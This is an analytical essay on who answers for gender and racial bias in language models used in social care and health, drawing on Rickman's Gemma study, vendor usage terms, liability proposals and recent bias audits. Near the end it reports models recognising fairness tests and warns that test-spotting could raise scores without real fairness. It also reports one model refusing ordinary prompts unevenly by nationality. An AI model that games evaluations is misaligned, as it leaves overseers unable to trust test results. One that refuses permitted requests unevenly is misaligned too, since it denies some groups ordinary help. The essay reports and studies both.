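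The Gemini API terms also incorporate Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which forbids automated decisions that seriously damage people's rights in fields such as healthcare and social welfare if no human supervises them. The API terms, which ban use in clinical practice, do not govern customers who use Google's cloud platform directly, so a council that gets Gemini that way has a different contract. The prohibited use policy may still apply there, as it did to MedLM.

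The older Gemma models have much looser terms. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (21 February 2024) forbids the "illegal or unlicensed practice" of any profession, including medicine. A qualified social worker who summarises case notes is not practising without a licence, so this rule would not obviously prohibit the use Rickman tested. The policy also forbids automated decisions in healthcare and social welfare, but a summary that a manager reads before deciding is not an automated decision.

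Another clause comes closer, forbidding users from generating content that "may have unfair or adverse impacts on people", particularly in connection with protected characteristics. On a literal reading, a council would break this rule whenever Gemma described Mrs Smith's needs more vaguely than Mr Smith's, even though the fault was in Google's model. But the surrounding examples concern hatred, bullying and violence, so Google probably had deliberate abuse in mind.

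Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), last modified on 1 April, apply to the older generations of Gemma, while Gemma 4 has a separate licence. The terms make users "solely responsible" for deciding whether Gemma is appropriate for their use, and disclaim any warranty that it is fit for a particular purpose.

The Gemini terms ban use in clinical practice and the Gemma terms do not, but this difference does not seem to reflect a judgement about risk. Google's *Model Page* (2024) for the first Gemma describes a lightweight model built from the same research as Gemini. There is no reason to think the lightweight version is safer for patients.

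MedGemma's terms come closest to the deployer view. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (15 November 2024) define clinical use as "any use in diagnosis or treatment of patients". They permit it, but users must get authorisation from a health regulator where the law requires it. Users must also avoid anything that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device, and must cover Google's losses if their use of the model injures someone. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans almost the same uses as Gemma's policy.

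Google says explicitly that whoever builds on the model must test it. Google's *MedGemma*, a guide for software developers, lists summarisation as a possible use and says the model "requires validation on the developer's intended use case". Even rewording the model's instructions requires the same level of validation as any other change. Golden and Mahvar (2026), in *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*, likewise describe Google's health models as starting points.

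The Gemini API's ban on clinical use does not fully fit the view that deployers must validate a model. It would apply even to a hospital that had tested Gemini on thousands of its own records and found no bias. The ban therefore gives nobody a reason to do such testing, though it may keep some patients away from an untested tool.

Anthropic regulates how people use its models' output. *Updating our Usage Policy* explains that Anthropic first set requirements for "high-risk" uses, including those affecting healthcare decisions, because such decisions can have serious consequences and call for specialised expertise. In 2025, *Usage policy update* limited the requirements to output that reaches consumers, which excluded dealings between businesses. The current *Usage Policy* applies them to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation. This version took effect on 12 November 2026, according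 to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms.

High-risk recommendations now include those about a person's diagnosis, their place on a waiting list, and whether they qualify for a public service or how much of it they get. A qualified person must review the recommendation and have the power to change it, and the individual must be told that AI was involved. Some decisions wholly in the individual's favour, such as granting a public service, can skip the review, but granting a reduced amount does not count as wholly favourable.

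However, Anthropic exempts internal summarisation that is not itself the final recommendation. That exemption seems to cover a summary of care notes, even if a manager relies on that summary to decide how many hours of help someone gets. Anthropic also does not require a bias test for the uses it does regulate, and reviewing individual cases is no substitute for one.

The practical differences are easiest to see with three tasks that a care service might give a model:

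| Terms | Summarising notes for a social worker | Advising a patient about symptoms | Deciding how much care someone gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API (March 2026) | Probably allowed, but "clinical practice" has no definition | Forbidden | Forbidden if automated, harmful and unsupervised |
| Gemma 1 to 3 (policy of February 2024) | No clear ban | Forbidden if it amounts to unlicensed practice | Forbidden if automated |
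| MedGemma (November 2024) | No clear ban, but Google calls for validation | As for Gemma, with any authorisation the law requires | Forbidden if automated |
| Anthropic (November 2026) | Allowed, outside the high-risk rules | Allowed with qualified review and disclosure | Allowed, usually with qualified review and always with disclosure |

The task Rickman tested is the one these terms restrict least.

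### "Never suggested", "advise against" and "may not"

A developer may say that it never suggested a use, that it advises against it, or that it prohibits it. Discussions of intended use often treat these statements as equivalent, although they give a buyer very different amounts of information.

When a developer responds, "We never said it was for this," it is describing only its own past statements. A council can't tell from that response whether the use is safe or whether anyone has tested it.

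Google DeepMind warns that MedGemma's output is "not intended to directly inform clinical diagnosis" or decisions about managing and treating patients, and that the model is not for use without appropriate validation, adaptation or modification. A hospital may still decide to use the model after its own tests, but it would do so knowing about these limits.

A prohibition, such as the Gemini API's ban on use in clinical practice, is a condition of the contract. A customer who ignores it is in breach however well the model performs. The same Gemini terms also warn users not to rely on the service for medical advice. Someone summarizing the terms can easily confuse the prohibition with the warning.

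According to Technology Magazine, Google replied that it had never suggested a medical use for Gemma, which is the weakest kind of reply. Digital Watch described the model as "not intended for medical use", which sounds more like a warning, and a hurried reader might take it for a prohibition. Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* (2025) left the point out and reported only that Google would examine the findings. Google could not accurately have said that its terms ruled out all medical use of Gemma, because the policy then in place for the model Rickman tested barred only unlicensed practice and the other specific abuses it listed.

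Even the weak statement is hard to reconcile with what Google now publishes. In its Intended Use Statement, Google says that users could build products with Gemma to "generate reports based on medical data" and to help with administrative work in healthcare settings, "such as summarizing notes". The Intended Use Statement is undated, so Google may have written it after the August 2025 reply. But a council that reads it today would reasonably conclude that summarising care notes is a use Google has in mind.

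Google could have defended itself better by pointing to its 2024 page for the first Gemma, where it encourages users to monitor continuously for bias, using measurements and human review. It would then at least have told councils what to do next.

### What validation would take

Rickman's study is a good template for a council testing a product that summarises its care notes for managers. However, the council should test the whole product, with the supplier's own instructions, whereas Rickman tested the language model on its own.

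The council would begin with a random sample of its own records, including the long and untidy ones. It would make a sex-swapped copy of each record, using a different program from the one under test. Staff would check the copies and drop any that no longer make sense. The product under test would then summarise both versions of each remaining record.

Staff who do not know the purpose of the test could read the summaries and note whether each one mentions the person's most serious need, which someone has already identified from the full record. Let n be the number of records, b the number where only the man's summary mentions that need, and c the number where only the woman's does. The gap between the sexes is

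d = (b − c) / n

If the gap is small, its 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(b + c) / n

Subtracting c allows for chance differences, as in OpenAI's name test. If the summaries disagree in 20% of records, the margin is about 9 percentage points for a sample of 100 and about 3 for a sample of 1,000.

The council must decide what gap it will accept before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to pick a figure that the product meets. If it chooses 5 points, the product should pass only if the whole range, from d minus the margin to d plus the margin, lies within 5 points of zero. With 100 records, the product can't pass even if the measured gap is zero. With 1,000, it passes if the measured gap is about 2 points or less.

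This is stricter than asking whether the gap is statistically significant. It needs to be, because a small test will usually show no significant difference even if the model is biased. A council that tested 40 records and found no such difference would have learned very little.

Five points is only an illustration. A missed need might matter less in a summary for a worker who knows the person well than in one for a manager deciding which cases are urgent. The council can make that judgement, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which give no pass mark for bias, cannot. The council could also run Rickman's word counts on the same summaries to catch differences in tone that a check for one important need would miss.

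A pass applies only to the version the council tested. The council would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model and, if Google's advice on MedGemma is right, whenever the supplier rewrites the instructions. The council may not notice either change if the model is hosted, so its contract needs to require the supplier to announce both in advance and, ideally, to keep the old version running until the new one has passed.

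### Deployers who cannot do this alone

One objection is that most deployers could not validate a model themselves. Few councils employ anyone who has done this kind of work, and a care home or small charity almost certainly doesn't. They buy a finished product and may not know which model it uses.

Many deployers also lack the data. Rickman obtained only 617 usable portraits from a whole London borough. On the assumptions above, that many records would give a margin of about 3.5 points, which is enough for a limit of 5 but not 3. A council could lose fewer records than Rickman, who excluded some because of a small graphics card. But a care home with 50 residents would have a margin of about 12 points. Summarising each record several times would average out some of the random word choice, but it would not make the sample of residents more varied.

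The usual reply is that the deployer must make sure the test happens but need not run it. The supplier is the natural choice to run it, because it knows which model it uses, writes the instructions, and could test each new version once for all its customers. But the supplier also has an interest in a good result, so buyers should ask for the method, the sample size and the counts for each sex rather than accept an assurance that the product is fair.

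Published guides can help buyers decide what to ask. The American Medical Association's *AI tool evaluation guide* tells them to ask whether a tool reflects their own population, whether it discloses possible biases, and whether there is a plan for monitoring it and telling users about updates. CHAI, the US Coalition for Health AI, has guidance on summarising notes that uses hospital discharge summaries as its example. But a small care home that asks a supplier about bias has no easy way to check the answer.

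Shared testing would deal with that better. Several councils could pool their records in one secure environment and pay a university to test the main products whenever they change. Each council would then need only a smaller check for anything unusual about its own notes. Much of the method already exists. The NIHR Policy Research Unit in Adult Social Care, which funded Rickman's work, presents that work as a framework for finding and addressing bias, and the code is public. The main obstacles are getting permission to use the records, which took Rickman more than a year, and deciding who pays.

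This reply makes the view workable in practice but weakens one of its premises, that testing depends on the deployer's own records. If one test can serve many councils, much of the bias is not local. Gemma's gap in health terms appeared even with Rickman's artificial notes, and Google could have run a similar test before releasing the model.

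## The view that developers answer for the uses they can foresee

People who take this view think Google should have run that test. They expect a developer to know roughly what people use its models for, to test the uses where bias could do harm, and to act when an outsider finds something it missed. They don't expect it to predict that a particular London borough will feed pen portraits into its model. They think releasing a newer version is not enough, because the fault remains in every product that still runs the old one. A disclaimer isn't enough for them either, because it passes responsibility to buyers without telling them what is wrong.

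### Why they look to the developer

Developers know a good deal about how their models are used for medical questions. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a study of health advice from AI models, cites OpenAI's estimate that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's service terms describe its services as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) finds this somewhat at odds with ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, noting how many people already asked ChatGPT about health. The terms and the usage figures can both be true, since many health questions involve no diagnosis, but a company that advertises such figures can't also claim that it didn't foresee the use. Google is in a similar position over care notes, at least now that its Intended Use Statement for Gemma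 gives summarising notes in healthcare settings as an example.

Medical disclaimers have also become rarer, appearing in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025). Even if included, a disclaimer saying that the model is not a doctor would not have warned anyone about the bias in Gemma's summaries of women.

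An older argument rests on how widely these models are used. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) compared bias in a widely shared model to a fault in a part used in many cars or aircraft, and concluded that developers of such models "bear greater responsibilities of care" than others.

The evidence that bias spreads in this way is mixed. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested four models on sentences that mention two occupations and a "he" or "she". The model had to pick the person the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, the study measured how much more often the model picked it for "he" than for "she", first by letting the model continue the text and then by giving it instructions. The two sets of gaps correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model, so if a model treated an occupation as male without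 instructions, it nearly always did so with them. Instructions written to remove the bias did not do so reliably.

A high correlation means that the pattern of bias is similar, but its size can still differ. In the larger of two Llama 3 models, the average gap fell from about 22 percentage points to 10 with a plain instruction, while in another model, Falcon, it fell only from 29 to 28. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about cause. Most earlier studies, which retrained models instead of instructing them, found that bias did not carry over. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) also reports mixed results on whether sharing a model makes outcomes more alike, and much depended on how people adapted the model. A supplier's instructions might therefore shrink Gemma's gap between women and men, but Google could not safely assume that they would.

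The developer's control over training is a stronger basis for holding it responsible. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is safe. That claim is too strong for an open-weight model, which anyone with the skill can retrain. But a council cannot inspect Gemma's original training data, and it would be unreasonable to expect a social services department to retrain a language model.

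Deployers mostly rely on staff to catch what a model gets wrong. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) cites hiring experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased system followed its racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. Care managers may behave differently, but Gemma's bias was mild enough that a reader would hardly notice it.

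### What they would require of developers

Rickman makes the mildest proposal, that regulators should require measurement of bias in language models used in long-term care. The measurements would cover gender, ethnicity and other legally protected characteristics. But Rickman does not specify who should do the measuring. If councils must do it, the proposal amounts to legally required validation. If Google must do it, Google will have to find out whether anyone uses Gemma in care, which it currently has no reliable way of doing.

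Marin-Llobet and colleagues want a public register of biases. Independent auditors would run the same tests on successive models, so that anyone could see whether the models were getting better or worse. They would look especially for covert bias, which affects a model's decisions even when its answers to direct questions about a group show no bias. Rickman's test of Gemma was of this kind, since it included no questions about women in general.

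To give the register some force, they borrow from other industries. Just as a new refrigerator must meet a minimum standard of efficiency, a new model should not be more biased than the last. Regulators could bar badly biased models from high-stakes fields, much as they limit who may take a drug with serious side effects. Developers could pay a tax that rose with the degree of bias and the model's sales or usage. They would also share liability with the model's users, and bear more of it if they had failed to disclose a bias that made the use risky. (Lehr owns equity in a company that works on removing bias from models, though it did not fund the paper.)

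The tax would work badly for Gemma because there are no sales to tax and no usage figures. A bar has a similar weakness because it would not affect copies already in use.

The Future of Life Institute's bill offers a detailed example of how developers and deployers might share liability. It would treat the developer as the model's manufacturer. To decide whether the model was defective, a court would consider whether the developer had tested it for any high-risk field where people would foreseeably use it. The court could also find the model defective if the developer had failed to warn deployers of a risk it knew or should have known about. An injured person could recover full damages from either the developer or the deployer, and whichever paid could reclaim a share from the other.

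Contracts could not undo this, so the clause in Google's MedGemma terms that makes users cover Google's losses would be void for claims under the bill. But the Future of Life Institute limits the bill to models that could cause death, serious injury or comparable harm if nobody controlled them, and a small model like Gemma might not qualify.

Liability is also poorly suited to this sort of bias. Mrs Smith would have to show that she received less care because of the model, and her own summary would be her only evidence. Lawsuits might therefore work against a model that invents a diagnosis but not against one that is consistently vaguer about women than about men.

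Reporting channels work at an earlier stage, when a researcher has found a fault and wants someone to act. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Google's AI channel covers security vulnerabilities and sends complaints about content elsewhere, so a researcher with a finding like Rickman's might not know where to send it. The team's own system, also called FLARE-AI, accepts any kind of flaw. A researcher fills in one form, with as few as six answers, and can send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once, though none of them has to reply.

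*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) sets out a process that would require the developer to answer a researcher's report. The researcher submits inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced. The developer checks that these samples support the report, then decides whether the behaviour conflicts with the intent and limits stated in the model card. If the developer rejects the report, the researcher can appeal to an independent panel, which may see the developer's confidential data. If the developer accepts the report, the samples stay on file so that they can be rerun on later versions in case the fault returns.

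Those reruns would have addressed Google's remark that Rickman had tested an old generation of the model. Rickman could have submitted the artificial notes, but many researchers would need to send more than they now publish. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers and found that only 20 recommended ways to apply their findings in real systems.

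With an open-weight model, the hardest step is telling the people who use it about a bias. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends disclosure centres that pass each report to everyone who subscribes to its tag, such as "Llama 3.3". A software supplier that subscribed to a Gemma tag could have heard of Rickman's study at once, even though Google has no list of suppliers.

On 11 August 2025, the day the study appeared, these proposals would have had very different effects on Google:

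| Proposal | What Google would have had to do | What it could have left undone |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory measurement | Measure the bias, if the duty fell on developers | Warning deployers, fixing the model |
| Public register | Nothing, because auditors would test the model and publish the result | Replying, fixing the model |
| Bar on high-stakes release | Stop offering the model for care, if the bias was high | Tracing copies already in use |
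| Bias tax | Pay more, if anyone could estimate usage | Everything else |
| Shared liability | Nothing at once, though silence would add to its liability | Repeating the test in public |
| Common reporting form | Nothing | Replying |
| Coordinated disclosure | Check the samples, accept or reject the report, and defend any rejection on appeal | Warning councils directly |

In a complete response, Google would have acknowledged the study that day, rerun the test on old and new versions, and posted a warning where people download the model. It would then have fixed the fault or withdrawn the version, and published the results. Cattell and colleagues mention the standard practice of giving a company 90 days before publishing a flaw. Rickman's working paper came out more than four months before the article, so on that timetable Google could have had results ready in August.

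### How much a developer can foresee

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) gives the main reason for doubt, which is that many uses of a general-purpose model will be "hard, if not impossible, to foresee". A company that builds software for one task often works with its customers and knows what they will do with it, but the developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, similarly thought such developers unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, according to *AI liability*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman.

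Whether a use is foreseeable depends largely on how it is described. Nobody at Google could have foreseen that one London borough would use a model to summarise pen portraits. But a developer can foresee that someone will use one to summarise records about ill people, and it can test for that without imagining every customer.

Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause for uses that a developer really did fail to foresee. Once a use passed some threshold, such as a set share of users or number of deployments, the developer would have to accept reports about it, whatever the model card covered. They do not specify the threshold. The developer of a hosted model could count its users, but for Gemma someone would have to survey deployers.

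### Open-weight releases and a single score

Developers of open-weight models have a more practical objection. They may earn nothing from a council that downloads the model, and they have no control over it afterwards. If anyone harmed by a product built on the model could sue them, some might stop releasing models, which would be a loss to anyone who, like Rickman, has to keep confidential records inside a secure environment.

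This objection is strongest against the Future of Life Institute's bill. Under that bill, developers that release open-weight models count as manufacturers, and they are not excused when others modify the model in ways the developers should have expected. The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, would also make developers liable for foreseeable use and misuse. But it is less strict about failure to warn, because such a claim would depend on what the developer knew, or should have foreseen, when the product left its control. Unless Google should have found the fault earlier, Rickman's study would count against the company only for copies that people downloaded after the study.

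A narrower duty would burden developers much less. They would test before release, take reports, post warnings and publish results, all of which they can do without knowing who has the model. Few developers seem likely to give up open-weight releases because of such a duty.

Another problem with a tax or a bar is that it needs a single figure for bias, and measures of bias conflict. Whoever chose the measure would largely decide who paid, and developers would tune their models to it. A duty to repeat a test and publish the counts avoids this problem because it needs no overall score.

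### What deployers would still have to do

If developers are liable, councils may stop checking the tools they use. The US Senate bill gives some grounds for this worry. A court would have to dismiss the deployer from a case on request if the developer was before the court and able to pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. A council that had never tested its note summariser could therefore be dismissed.

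Other supporters of developer responsibility would also hold deployers partly responsible. The Vermont Legislature's *H.792* (2026), a bill, would require developers to make systems safe in reasonably foreseeable use and deployers to ensure that the products are safe. The Future of Life Institute would have courts divide the cost partly according to who had information about the model's behaviour and risks. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) divides the work similarly. It assigns developers the tasks of identifying foreseeable uses and running the tests that need direct access to the model or its training data, while deployers assess the risks they are better placed to see and report serious biases to the developer.

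Dividing responsibility in a particular case requires knowing where the fault came from. A council could find out fairly cheaply by running the same sex-swapped notes through the supplier's product and through the underlying model on its own, provided it knows which model the product uses. A gap that appears in both probably began with the developer, while one that appears only in the product probably came from the supplier's instructions.

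## Are newer versions less biased?

Companies have sometimes removed most of a bias within months of hearing about it. The best example predates today's chatbots and involves programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It is harder to say whether language models have improved in the same way, because researchers test them on different tasks, with different measures, and often disagree about models released around the same time.

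### The 2019 re-audit of face analysis

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face-analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. They used photographs of members of parliament, fairly evenly balanced by gender and skin tone. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 20.8% to 34.7%, according to *Gender Shades*, MIT Media Lab's summary of the results. On lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's product made no errors and IBM's had an error rate of 0.3%.

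The researchers sent their paper to the companies in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the companies' new versions in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first study? | Errors on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
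| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

IBM released its new version in 66 days, and the other two companies took about 190. The products also became more accurate overall, so the companies did not have to trade accuracy for fairness. This is good evidence that a new version can fix a bias quickly.

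It also suggests that companies fix what outsiders publicise. In August 2018, Amazon's product was about as inaccurate on darker-skinned women as the worst of the publicly named products had been a year earlier. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products might also have improved over that year, from a worse start.

Amazon's response in January 2019 was much like Google's response to Rickman. Matt Wood, an executive in its cloud business, told the trade site Biometric Update that the researchers had not used the latest version of the product, Rekognition, or tested it the way customers would use it. He said that an up-to-date version had produced no false matches at a 99% confidence threshold. But Amazon's test matched faces to identities, while the researchers had tested whether Rekognition could identify a person's gender. Amazon had released a significant update in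 November 2018, after the re-audit. Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* mentions a retest that found no improvement but gives no date, so the retest may have come before the update.

Someone other than the developer should do the retesting, as IBM's own figures show. IBM repeated the test on its new version and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini found. But IBM had counted only answers in which the program was at least 99% confident, which left out many of the hard cases.

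Improvement on one task may not carry over to another. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 face-recognition programs and found that many falsely matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Guessing gender also has a right answer for every photograph, unlike summarizing someone's care needs, so the fault was easy to measure and engineers had a clear target.

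### From GPT-2 to GPT-5

In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) compared several generations of OpenAI's language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Each model continued openings such as "Women can" and "Why are women so", and the same openings about men and about people in general. The team tested 15 set-ups, including GPT-5 with and without extra instructions, and collected 10,000 completions about each group from each set-up, for a total of 450,000.

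The early models repeatedly wrote about rape, mostly in text about women. A program that sorts text by topic found 15 clusters of completions about rape. Fourteen came from GPT-2 and the earlier GPT-3 models, one from the last GPT-3 model, and none from GPT-4 or GPT-5.

Wyer and colleagues argue that the bias then changed form instead of disappearing, which they call "harm laundering". Without extra instructions, GPT-5 mentioned breast cancer in 701 of its 10,000 completions about men and in none about women. Detoxify, a program that scores text for offensive language, did not flag such completions, because none of them was offensive by itself. On REGARD, which scores how favourably a text portrays a group, the gap between women and men tended to be larger in later models (a correlation of 0.55 with release date), but on Detoxify it did not.

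This part of the argument is weaker. "Men can get breast cancer" is worth saying because many people don't know it, whereas few writers would point out that women can. The opening words may therefore have produced much of that gap. The correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.81, and it uses the size of the gap but ignores its direction. For GPT-4, the completions for women were less negative than those for men.

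The team's own human check suggests a large improvement. People who didn't know which model had written each completion judged a sample of those that one program had marked as sexist and Detoxify had passed. They found 77% of the GPT-2 sample demeaning or stereotyping, compared with 69% for GPT-3, none for GPT-4 and 8% for GPT-5. There were only 62 such completions in all, but the drop is too big to dismiss. On this evidence, demeaning discrimination fell sharply and a subtler difference in subject matter appeared, although the paper's subtitle describes discrimination as "transformed rather than reduced".

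Wyer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of safety training from other changes between generations, such as new training data. They deliberately used openings that invite stereotypes, so their figures do not show how often ordinary users would see stereotypes. Even within GPT-5, text about women mentioned men more often than text about men mentioned women, and extra instructions cut that gap from 41 percentage points to 9.

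A new version of a model can introduce a difference that earlier versions did not have. The breast cancer pattern, for example, did not appear in any of the earlier generations.

### Recent models on health tasks

Among health tasks, the improvement in newer models looks clearest in pain treatment. An earlier study, Q-Pain, created a set of clinical cases and found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated the patients in them differently by race and gender. In November 2026, Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave recent models 50 of those cases and six new cases. They began with four open-weight models, then widened the study to 24 configurations (each a model at particular settings) of 17 models, including hosted models such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

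Each case appeared with eight identities, combining four races and two sexes. The prompt either stated the identity or suggested it through a name. Young and Matthews compared every other identity with a white man who had the same case. Some of the 1,386 comparisons in the wider study would look significant by chance, so they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. No difference was statistically significant after the correction. On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

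When Young and Matthews instead applied a correction within each configuration, six differences remained, all favouring Black patients. The results on opioids were less precise. The first, smaller study could not rule out differences of around 20 percentage points in how often models recommended a strong opioid, so the results do not prove that the models were fair.

The study is directly relevant to Google's remark about the third generation because it included the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which showed no difference by race or sex that remained significant after correction. This is mildly encouraging, but the model only had to give a pain score, choose a treatment and write a one-sentence explanation. Rickman found bias in the first Gemma's prose, and Young and Matthews did not analyse the explanations.

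A study of chatbots' answers about childhood obesity gives a less favourable picture of recent models. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) typed 78 questions into the public websites of seven chatbots, three times each, and collected 1,638 answers. The versions included GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2. Most of the questions described two ten-year-olds who differed only in sex, race, family income or whether they lived in a city, and asked which child was more likely to become obese. The team used the majority answer from each set of three.

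The chatbots chose the child from the low-income household in 40 of 42 decisions. Most also chose the Black or Hispanic child over the white child on most aspects of obesity risk, such as diet and sleep. They disagreed about urban and rural children, with Western models tending to choose the rural child and Chinese models the urban one.

It is debatable how much of this is bias. Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States, so a model that has learned the statistics will reflect this. But the questions specified that all other conditions were equal, and much of the statistical difference comes from conditions such as food, income and neighbourhood, so "equal" would usually have been a better answer. A parent who asks about one child would also get a different kind of answer than a comparison of two children, so the study probably shows more about what the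 models associate with each group than about the advice they give.

All seven chatbots passed the study's check for stigmatising language every time, but there was still unequal treatment, as in Gemma's summaries. The study found these differences in recent models but tested no earlier versions, so it cannot show whether they have grown or shrunk.

Hospitals may also use several copies of a model together, which a test of the model alone does not cover. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, built teams of five copies that each assessed an emergency patient, read some of the others' answers and revised their own. A further step combined the answers into one urgency level, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The researchers tested five open-weight models and four communication patterns on 120 real cases, changing only the patient's stated race.

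Before any discussion, changing "White" to "Black" altered the urgency level in 6% to 11% of readings, usually raising it. After discussion, all 20 combinations of model and pattern still gave Black patients slightly more urgent care on average. The gaps ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 of a level, equivalent to moving about two to seven patients in every hundred up one level. An instruction to ignore race at the final step barely changed this. Asking every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

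The team's preferred remedy described the patient to each copy of the model as a different race and left race out of the version given to the final step. Hiding the patient's race from every copy was simpler and also worked, because the decision could not then depend on it, and accuracy hardly changed. A supplier of care software could try something similar by removing names and sex from a record before the model summarises it and restoring them afterwards. That would not need a new model, although other details in the notes might still reveal the person's sex.

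### Why the verdicts differ

The pain and emergency studies have more similar results than their seemingly contradictory conclusions suggest. Both tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. In the emergency study, changing the patient's race altered the model's first answer 110 times, and in 99 of those cases it rated the Black patient as more urgent. In the pain study, the model showed no significant difference by race, but 15 of the 17 configurations that answered the Q-Pain cases rated Black patients' pain slightly higher than white patients' when the prompt stated their race, typically by 0.03 points.

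Both studies found small differences towards more care for Black patients, the reverse of the undertreatment that researchers have found among human clinicians. Young and Matthews tested whether each difference was large and certain enough to survive correction. *Disparity Laundering* examined whether the differences were consistently in the same direction. They were in all 20 combinations, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because every combination used the same 120 cases and each model appeared in four combinations. Still, a split of 99 changes to 11 is hard to attribute to chance.

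The task probably matters too. Young and Matthews had earlier tested hosted models on emergency triage in *EQUITRIAGE*, where changing the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of the answers, depending on the model. A developer that wants to show its new version is fairer therefore has to test it on the task the old one failed.

A bias test needs a noise floor for comparison, which is the share of answers that change when the question stays the same. In the first part of the pain study, Gemma 3 gave different answers about a strong opioid in 17.9% of pairs of identical prompts. When the prompts differed in the patient's stated race or sex, the figure was 19.3%. Reported alone, the second figure would make Gemma 3 look very biased, although most of the changes were random. Random changes should go equally often in both directions, however, so changes that go mostly one way can still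 reveal bias even if the total is close to the noise floor.

The choice of names can also skew results. Gemma 3 seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men, but most of the difference came from one name, Greg Baker. The other patients' average rating was 0.133 points higher than his, but only 0.010 higher than that of Todd Walsh, the other white man. A study with one name for each group could have reported this as a difference between races.

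The design of a test can affect its results as much as the groups it compares. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five recent models about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients who differed only in name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But when a model ranked four candidates, the candidate listed first gained about 0.11 of a place. That was nearly twice the largest demographic effect on the same rankings, although the difference between the two effects was uncertain.

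Rewording the instructions at first seemed to have an even larger effect, turning an advantage for Black applicants into a disadvantage. Vohra and Ravikiran then noticed that the Black and white names in that part of the test were attached to different applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect of wording fell from 0.32 points to 0.01. A company comparing its old and new models could easily make the same mistake, since specialists made it in a study of how such tests go wrong. It should give both models the same records in the same order.

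Models may also recognise when they are being tested for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models job applications that differed only in the names, the models ranked the applications equal every time and, when asked, usually described the request as a test of fairness or bias. The models also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the equal rankings don't show that they were hiding a preference. But a new version that is better at spotting tests could score better without becoming fairer in use. Rickman's method is less vulnerable to this problem because the model saw one record at a time, with no other to compare it with.

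Many researchers discard a model's refusals because there is no answer to score. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) showed in *Refusal Is Not Scored* that this can hide unequal treatment. They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. On questions about social situations, such as renting someone a room, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none.

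Including the refusals in the scoring did not solve the problem. Kashif and colleagues ran seven scoring tools on them, and none detected the difference in refusals between groups. Several tools scored polite refusals as unbiased, so the group that Llama refused more often appeared to be treated better. The researchers recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the scores for the remaining answers.

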